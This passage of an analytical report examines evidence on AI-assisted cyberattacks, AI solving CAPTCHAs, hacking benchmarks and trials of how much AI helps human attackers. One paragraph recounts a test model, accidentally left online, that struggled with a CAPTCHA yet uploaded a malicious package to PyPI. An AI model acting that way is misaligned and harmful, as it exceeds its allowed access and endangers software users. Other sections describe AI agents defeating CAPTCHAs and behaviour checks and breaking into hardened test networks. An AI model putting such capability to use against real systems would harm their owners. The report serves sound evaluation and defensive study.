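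The kits alone could explain most of the rise, because they make a rare technique available to criminals who could not have built the tools. AI may have made the kits cheaper to develop and the messages more convincing, but the percentage doesn't show how much each of these contributed. It is good evidence that Huntress's customers faced much more of one kind of attack, but not that attackers who use AI became 15 times as active.

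### The rise of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had told the agency of incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, originally built for security testing, let AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. The NCSC said one called Artex was receiving the most attention.

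This ties the rise to AI much more directly than SlashNext's argument from timing, because the NCSC described incidents in which attackers used a specific kind of tool. The agency also sees reports from many organisations, not just one company's customers. But "a marked rise" could mean 30% or 1,000%. Some of the rise could come from victims and investigators becoming more alert to AI, although this seems unlikely to explain a rise that the NCSC's incident handlers considered worth a public warning.

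The NCSC said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Attacks could plausibly multiply this way, because an attacker who can use the same method against far more targets will find more of them unprotected.

Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were using AI to find and fix far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne's warning is compatible with the later statement, which concerned attacks on weaknesses that were already well known. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part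 of the agency's annual review, forecasts that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed and scale of attacks, whereas the November statement described attacks that had already happened.

The clearest number comes from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 reports a day, at least roughly eight times the spring rate, and too large a difference to be due to chance. The regulator's count can't rise because it gained customers, as a vendor's can, and it covers breaches rather than blocked attempts.

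The number of reports can still rise faster than the number of attacks. If criminals break into one software supplier, each of its customers may have to report a breach. Organisations may also report more readily when cyberattacks are in the news. The evidence linking the rise to AI is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the 830 includes every breach through unauthorised access, whether or not AI was involved. The regulator could strengthen the link by publishing how many of the reports included evidence of an AI tool.

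The FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI explicitly linked these campaigns to AI, so the warning adds to the evidence that attackers were using AI against important targets that autumn. It can't be used to calculate how much attacks had increased, because "since at least October" gives only the latest date by which the campaigns had begun, with no comparison to an earlier period.

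## How accurate are AI programs that solve CAPTCHAs?

Accuracy depends mostly on the type of puzzle. Programs have read distorted text almost perfectly since 2013. But in a test published in September 2026, three general AI models solved only 49% to 69% of a varied set of puzzles, while people solved 94%. The two most repeated claims are that bots are up to 99.8% accurate and beat humans, and that AI solves 100% of Google's picture test. Both come from older programs that were each built for one kind of puzzle.

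CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites use these tests to stop programs from creating accounts, copying content or posting spam in bulk. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic, in that the task should require little effort from a person but substantial resources from software. A CAPTCHA can therefore be useful even if programs sometimes pass it.

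### The origin of the 99.8%

The first claim comes from a 2023 study by Searles and colleagues, who measured how well 1,400 people solved CAPTCHAs but took all the figures for bots from earlier papers. They recruited the participants through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The last column of this table gives the year of the paper that reported each bot's accuracy.

| CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy | Year |
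|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% | 2013 |
| Google checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% | 2016 |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | Not available | 5.3 | 96% | 2019 |
| Google pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% | 2020 |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% | 2021 |

The bots' speed and accuracy on distorted text come from two different papers, so the table doesn't show that any one program achieved both. The human figure for text measures agreement rather than accuracy, because Searles and colleagues gave each puzzle to three people and checked whether their answers matched. Ignoring capitalization raises agreement from 50–84% to 73–93%.

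The 99.8% figure comes from *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked at Google, on the teams responsible for Street View and for reCAPTCHA, the company's CAPTCHA service. They had built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs, and tried the same approach on reCAPTCHA's hardest distorted text. They trained the network on millions of CAPTCHA images and tested it on 100,000 others. Each image contained one word, already cropped from a two-word puzzle, so the network did not have to find the puzzle on a web page or submit an answer.

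Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their result did not make reCAPTCHA as a whole less effective, because the service also considered other information about the visitor. Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014) reported this along with the result. The 99.8% figure is a sound measurement on a large sample, but the program predates ChatGPT by almost nine years. When Searles and colleagues later inspected 200 popular websites, only 14 used distorted text, while 68 used reCAPTCHA, which had switched to checkboxes and pictures.

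Whether bots beat humans may also depend on which humans take part. On Google's pictures, the bot led by only four percentage points, 85% to 81%. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) later studied more than 3,600 people who encountered reCAPTCHA while creating an account or recovering a password. They got better at the checkbox version with more attempts. If the same is true of pictures, a more practised group could match the bot.

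### What "100%" counts

The second claim comes from *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), in which Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer tested a program on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHAv2. The page asks visitors to select, for example, every picture that contains a bus, and they may have to complete several such challenges before it accepts them as human.

The 100% figure is the share of runs in which the program eventually passed. It needed an average of 2.71 challenges to pass, and as many as eight. In the researchers' tests on single pictures, the image model's top prediction among 13 kinds of object was right 82.4% of the time. The program also skipped some challenges because its model did not cover the object, and these skips did not count against the 100%.

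Plesner and colleagues made only 50 to 100 runs with each set-up. Even if every run succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 3% to 6%. One of their earlier set-ups passed about 20 times and then failed, as Google's page kept presenting new challenges until the researchers stopped after about 200.

They compared the program with one person, who needed 3.50 challenges per pass. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. The person also mostly got a different type of challenge than the program did, one in which new pictures replace those already clicked. The experiment shows that a program could get through Google's test about as easily as this person did, but not how it would compare with people in general.

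Plesner and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with 68–71% in earlier work. The 71% comes from a 2016 study by Sivakorn and colleagues, who counted the share of individual image challenges that their program solved. A program that solves 70% of challenges and can keep trying will pass within four attempts 99% of the time. Much of the apparent jump from 71% to 100% could therefore come from counting eventual passes instead of the share of individual challenges solved.

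### Accuracy per picture, per challenge and per session

A CAPTCHA challenge can contain several pictures, and a session on a website can include several challenges. If a program judges each picture correctly with probability *q* and must get all nine pictures in a grid right, it solves the challenge with probability *q*⁹. A program that judges 90% of pictures correctly would therefore solve only 39% of these challenges. To solve 90% of them, it would need to judge almost 99% of pictures correctly.

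A program's chance of passing a session depends on the website's rules. Let *p* be the probability that it solves one challenge. If the site requires three successes in a row, the program passes with probability *p*³. If the site allows three attempts and requires only one success, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

| Accuracy per challenge | Three successes required | Three attempts permitted |
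|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% |

The same 90% program could therefore appear in a headline as 73% accurate or as 99.9% accurate.

These formulas assume that each attempt is independent, but programs often fail repeatedly on the same kind of puzzle. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small AI model on CAPTCHAs, and it solved 70.5% of their test puzzles in one attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have solved 99.8% within five, but it solved 86.0% because it failed some puzzles almost every time. Websites usually show a new puzzle after a failure, which helps the program if the new puzzle is easier for it, but helps less if the puzzle is of the same type.

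### General AI models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tested general AI models instead of programs built for one CAPTCHA. These models can look at a web page and operate the mouse and keyboard. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), Luo and colleagues tested them on 225 puzzles of 20 types. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, while people solved 93.3%.

In late 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported success rates on Google's reCAPTCHAv2 of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. GPT-5 reasoned for so long that the challenges repeatedly timed out. Roundtable sells a system that detects bots without showing a puzzle, so it benefits if AI can solve puzzles. These rates are still far below the 100% from a year earlier, which suggests that a small specialised program can beat a much more capable general model at a narrow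 task.

Zhang and colleagues adopted the 20 puzzle types from *Open CaptchaWorld* but created new puzzles, 4,000 of which they used for testing. These are their results for six types and for the whole test:

| Puzzle | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold down a button | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Select the right animal | 98.5% | 90.5% | 100% | 98% |
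| Place a dot at a target | 88.5% | 63% | 15.5% | 100% |
| Slide a piece into position | 13.5% | 40% | 16.5% | 99.5% |
| Add up the dice | 9% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 83% |
| Select the right patches of a grid | 9% | 12.5% | 12% | 73.5% |
| All 20 types | 49.4% | 69.2% | 55.6% | 94.1% |

The best general model's score rose from 40% to 69% between the two tests, while the human score hardly changed. Some of the rise may be due to the software that connects the model to the page, since Zhang and colleagues say the tool used in the 2025 test can't perform some of the fine movements the puzzles require. The human score in the 2026 test comes from just two people. No single percentage describes these models well, because each solved some types of CAPTCHA almost perfectly and failed at others that most people find easy.

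CAPTCHA designers can also choose tasks that current models do badly. Liu and colleagues did this in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), where people solved 98.8% of puzzles at the first attempt and every AI model solved far fewer. The models often looked at the right part of the page but took the wrong action, such as clicking "Submit" before moving anything. These low scores don't show how well models solve the CAPTCHAs that most websites already use, because the puzzles were designed to be hard for AI.

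*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average for a general model. Across ten types of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Four of the eight models tested read all the distorted text correctly. On harder versions of five of the puzzle types, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24% and GPT-5.4 37%.

The researchers then repeated eight of the ten types with an additional check on how the model reached its answer, including whether its clicks and mouse movements were plausible. On these eight types, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, which moved it from first place to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45.0%, and GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 26.3%.

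Newer models have closed much of this gap. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine types of puzzle with behaviour checks. With the same general-purpose software, GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% and GPT-5.5, released about a month later, passed 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 61.1%. GPT-5.5 reached 80.0% with software the researchers designed for such tests.

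Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the choice of software can matter as much as the choice of model. In rough terms, though, the published results for 2026 show that general models reliably solve distorted-text puzzles. The better models pass about 60% to 80% of mixed or behaviour-checked puzzles in one attempt, but models still fail a few types of puzzle most of the time. Models released since these tests probably do better.

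### What accuracy says about attacks

Attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of using AI. Searles and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", businesses whose workers solve the puzzles. *COGNITION* (2025), a paper on defending CAPTCHAs against AI models, cites several commercial solving services, including one that offers both software and human workers. If these workers are about as accurate as the people in Zhang and colleagues' test, attackers could already pay for a success rate of about 94% on puzzles that AI often fails.

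For an attacker, the important number is the average cost of each pass, which is *c*/*p* if an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A program that is right half the time is cheaper than a perfect human worker if each of its attempts costs less than half as much as the worker's. Better AI can make large-scale abuse cheaper, but raising accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts the cost per pass by only a third if the cost of an attempt stays the same.

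Rijo's September 2026 article says that software now passes CAPTCHAs faster than people. That matches the times for most of the specialised bots in Searles and colleagues' table, but general AI models are much slower. In the October 2026 test with general-purpose software, GPT-5.5 took an average of 167 seconds per task, counting failures. People typically needed 15 to 32 seconds for the picture puzzles in the 2023 study, although those puzzles were different.

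A program that solves the puzzle may still be blocked. In 13 of 90 tasks in the October test, GPT-5.5 found the correct answer but failed the behaviour check. Plesner and colleagues found that reCAPTCHAv2 relies heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history. The same program needed an average of 8.38 challenges per pass without a real user's browsing data and 2.71 with it. The 2026 benchmarks ran on the researchers' own pages and did not reproduce all the checks that commercial websites make, so their scores may overstate success on real sites.

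A model can fail many attempts at a CAPTCHA and still achieve its goal, as an incident at Anthropic shows. The company was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model with restricted access, and had accidentally left it connected to the internet. The model tried to open an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, to upload a malicious package. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped it. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same images, unable to decide which shape was the odd one out, until the challenge expired. According to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), these efforts took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript, but the model did upload the package.

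## How much does AI add to an attacker's hacking ability?

The strongest AI models can now break into a hardened test network on their own for less than $200. Their uplift, meaning how much they add to what a human attacker could do without them, is less certain. A randomised trial of 157 people found no statistically significant uplift, but it ended in January 2026, before the models with the most striking test results were released. Most numbers people quote on this subject measure what a model can do by itself.

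### GPT-4 and the 87%

The claim that AI can exploit 87% of known vulnerabilities comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities, and it carried out a working attack on 13 of them. All 15 were one-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that are publicly known but that the system's owner has not yet fixed. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-4 the public description of the flaw and tools including a web browser and a command line. Without the description, GPT-4 had to find the flaw first, and it succeeded on only one of the 15, or 7%.

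The researchers picked vulnerabilities they could rebuild in an isolated environment, which ruled out closed-source products and many open-source flaws with incomplete documentation. They took fourteen from the CVE database, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and added one more because it was complex and severe. A set chosen this way can't represent known vulnerabilities in general. Even a random sample of 15 would leave wide margins of error. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 60% to 98% based on the 13 successes, and 0.2% to 32% based on the single success without a description.

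GPT-4 also had five attempts at each vulnerability, and the 87% counts every vulnerability it exploited at least once. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. The 87% is more relevant if an attacker can retry unnoticed, but if the defender blocks intruders after one failure, the 40% is. Fang and colleagues used the lower rate to estimate that each successful exploit cost $8.80, at $3.52 per attempt, compared with $25 for a human expert. They got the $25 by assuming, without timing anyone, that an expert would take half an hour at $50 an hour.

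Eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of them, so memory alone doesn't explain its success. But it could search the web, where security researchers sometimes post working attack code.

Every other AI model in the experiment scored 0%, as did two open-source vulnerability scanners. The scanner comparison means little, because the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and such tools cannot carry out a whole attack on their own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% figure without the number of cases and describes the scanners as "commercial". *Agentic AI Security* (2025) does mention that GPT-4 had the descriptions.

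These results are out of date. GPT-4 usually needed someone to tell it what the flaw was, whereas models in 2026 find unknown flaws in heavily tested software.

### Scores on larger tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. Later benchmarks contain many more vulnerabilities than the 15 from 2024, and much stronger models often score below 87% on them because the tasks are harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described several of these benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

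| Test | Cases | What the model must do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 | Exploit a known flaw, with five tries | GPT-4: 87% |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Make a program crash | Claude Opus 4.6: 74% |
| ExploitGym | 898 | Run its own code on the target | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Take control of a browser component | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| FrontierCyber | 226 | Solve challenges on real systems | GPT-6 Astra: 38% |

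In all of these tests except FrontierCyber, the model gets a description of the flaw. The GPT-6 Astra scores on ExploitGym and ExploitBench come from *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by noze about the OpenAI model's results.

GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% looks low partly because it is a share of all the flaws in ExploitGym, including those that don't permit this kind of attack. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws permit it. If the true figure is 65%, the value Epoch AI used, GPT-6 Astra exploited about two-thirds of the flaws it could have.

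The 100% on ExploitBench, by contrast, overstates how well GPT-6 Astra can exploit recent vulnerabilities. According to noze, the model scored only 39.0% on a new version of the benchmark built from vulnerabilities from the previous three months. It may have seen the older flaws, or attacks on them, during training, or the newer flaws may be harder.

Benchmarks also differ in how many attempts they allow. Most in Epoch AI's review count a single attempt, but Anthropic's benchmark of flawed cryptocurrency contracts allows eight, and OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16.

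Comparing two models on the same test avoids many of these problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

### A network with no planted weakness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

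AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models an objective and no further guidance. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defences and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

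GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The five-hour figure in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) comes from a single run, which cost about $50. The median time is about three times as long and better describes what an attacker could expect.

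The test conditions differed from a real attack in several ways, and not all of them made the models' task easier.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on success compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking requests were off | Raises it, unless the attacker can get round safeguards |
| No person or AI was watching for intruders and responding | Raises it |
| A router error let the models reach protected services from the start | Raises it |
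| A Windows security feature was off for technical reasons | Raises it |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Raises it for well-maintained networks |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |
| The models had no human help | Lowers it |

The router error weakens the claim that the models can compromise such a network from outside, because AISI had intended the models to break into machines at the network's edge first. The lack of defenders matters at least as much, because a model that experiments for 15 hours may set off alarms that a security team would act on. The test didn't measure how often that would happen.

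But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, also with its safeguards off, so easy conditions can't fully explain the newer models' success. The improvement between models is firmer evidence than the 100% success rate. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this one network is about 74% to 100%. Testing 12 different networks would give better evidence of how many organisations are at risk.

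AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public product. Some attackers can avoid safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In AISI's internal tests, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

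### How fast is ability growing?

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports two published AISI estimates of how fast AI models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks are growing. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model can complete at a given success rate. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9.

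| Date | AISI's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Time-horizon tasks | Doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success |
| February 2026 | Time-horizon tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens | Doubling every 4.7 months, at 80% success |
| April 2026 | Separate expert-level challenges | Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs |
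| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs |

The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. If the November estimate reached further back, part of the difference comes from the different periods. A few strong releases can also shift an estimate like this considerably. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since surpassed the earlier projections, so the 4.7-month estimate may already be too slow.

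The limit on tokens, the small units of text that models process, also makes the February estimate conservative. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but attackers can exceed it if they pay for more tokens.

The later results in the table can't be converted into a doubling time, because the two networks differ in size, defences and goal. A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't mean twice as many attacks or twice as much damage. When the UK government (2025) announced an AISI report on AI trends in December 2025, it described the measurements as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

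### Thousands of serious flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in real software, beyond the examples it described. Mythos Preview searched the software for flaws, and a second copy of the model filtered out trivial ones. The model also rated each flaw's severity.

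Expert contractors had checked 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, the total would include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

The main problem with this extrapolation is that the 198 findings were probably not a random sample. Anthropic's process sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first, and the model's ratings could have been better or worse on the rest. The sample size is a smaller problem, since the margin of error around 89% for a random sample of 198 would be about four percentage points either way.

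Outsiders could check very little in April, because software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints of documents) for some of its findings. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not that the flaw is real.

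Tom's Hardware objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews, which fairly described the evidence at the time. But the site also wrote that Anthropic had tested over 7,000 "open source software stacks", whereas Carlini and colleagues had described roughly 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in about 1,000 code repositories.

Much more checking has happened since:

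| | 7 April 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models included | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | All Claude models |
| Candidate flaws | "Thousands" | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 198 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | Not given | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Fixed by maintainers | Under 1% | 97 | 629 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, which notes that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that outside firms or Anthropic's own researchers had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% of them, or nearly 1,600, to be real. A real flaw can still be less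 severe than the model rated it.

Anthropic (2026) published the November figures on a public dashboard. The 6,009 confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers may never fix. Anthropic also chose the firms that did the reviews. The 629 fixes are harder to dispute, because the software's maintainers decided to make them. The number is small partly because fixing takes time. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by then, 3,225 of them without an independent check.

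There is now good evidence that Claude models have found thousands of real flaws. The evidence that thousands of them are serious is weaker, because the November totals cover every level of severity. About half of the roughly 90 CVE records listed on the dashboard had a high or critical rating, but Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The number of flaws a model finds depends on the search budget. Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, a thousand times for a total of almost $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they acknowledged that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. In Zero Energy, by contrast, every GPT-6.2 Astra run succeeded, so there were no failed runs to pay for.

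Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 and considered finding and exploiting flaws separately. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 predicted, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

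Four tests account for much of the jump: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own benchmark of cryptocurrency contracts. The review therefore relied partly on Anthropic's figures for its own model, but the other three tests also showed a large improvement, as did an Anthropic experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser. In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated it with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

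The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But during those months, Anthropic was giving selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing. The organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on older models.

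Epoch AI also cited curl, a widely used data-transfer program that several AI tools had already examined. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large body of code. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Both improvements reduce the time people need to act on a finding.

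### Why a model's own score isn't uplift

Measuring uplift requires comparing the success rate of people using AI with that of similar people without it. A benchmark score provides neither rate, because it measures the model without a person. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks alone. An expert who already solves 90% may gain little except speed. A novice who solves 5% could gain 55 percentage points by letting the model do all the work, or much less if they set it up badly or trust its mistakes. A person who corrects the model could also do better than either would alone, so 60% is not a maximum.

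Few controlled trials have measured how much AI improves people's hacking ability. AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, which describes it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI tools. Participants came from several skill levels because the trial was meant to represent lower-skilled attackers.

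RAND found no statistically significant uplift, according to a later summary in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost none of those who had it succeeded at the harder challenges.

This is useful evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't turn novices into capable hackers, but it doesn't show that uplift was zero. With about 78 people in each group, a comparison of success rates near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points. Giving each person several tasks would narrow that margin, and reporting each skill level separately would widen it. Tasks that almost everyone fails can also hide a benefit. If AI helps a novice complete four steps of a ten-step attack instead of two, a test that counts only complete attacks will show no difference.

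Other features of such trials can bias the result in either direction. Uplift tends to look smaller than it would be for a determined criminal when sessions are short, when volunteers have little practice with AI, or when members of the control group secretly use a chatbot. It tends to look larger when the test systems have no defenders or the tasks are similar to those in public tutorials.

Meta used a weaker design to test its model Llama 3 405B. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes 62 employee volunteers, half of them experts in offensive security. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice could have inflated its measured benefit, and tiredness could have reduced it. A difference in difficulty between the challenges could have skewed the result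 in either direction. Randomly assigning people to the two conditions, as RAND's trial did, avoids this problem.

Competitions provide larger samples but no random assignment. In March 2026 the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box published results from a three-day contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, and 1.7 times among the top 5%. Teams with AI agents may also have been more skilled or more committed, so these ratios don't measure how much the AI helped.

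IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) is a doubtful summary of this contest. Some weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower, but teams with AI had a larger relative advantage in challenges solved across the whole field than among the best teams. This is probably because the top human teams already solved so many challenges that AI had less room to help.

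*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a single participant, one of its own researchers, who had a systems engineering background but no hacking experience. She solved four of five competition challenges with an AI agent. Nobody knows how many she would have solved without it, and one motivated engineer can't represent novices in general.

### When the model does all the work

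The difference between a model's own score and uplift matters less as models need less help. GPT-4 needed a supporting program and a description of the flaw, and RAND's volunteers had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves. An agent that completes the whole attack needs only an instruction. If a novice can start the agent and leave it alone, their success rate approaches the agent's own. Almost all of that success is uplift, because the novice would have achieved close to nothing without the agent.

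Sperisen and colleagues followed RAND's trial by comparing AI agents with humans on hacking tasks. They concluded in June 2026 that the AI available by April gave many more people access to offensive abilities than the models of 2025 had, including people without special expertise. Their conclusion is probably right, given how much the agents have improved, but the comparison wasn't a second randomised trial. A novice carrying out a real attack must also get access to a capable model, choose a target, avoid being caught and profit from the break-in.

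According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much GPT-6.2 Astra would help a human attacker. Carlini and colleagues described Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues did not report how often such attempts produced no exploit.

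## How does a company's figure become an official finding?

An official body can make a company's figure look like its own finding by repeating it without the original limits. KnowBe4's 82.6% figure was based on phishing emails that its product detected over five months. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, presented it as a figure for social engineering worldwide. News sites credited ENISA, and KnowBe4 then quoted ENISA.

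### From one product to the whole world

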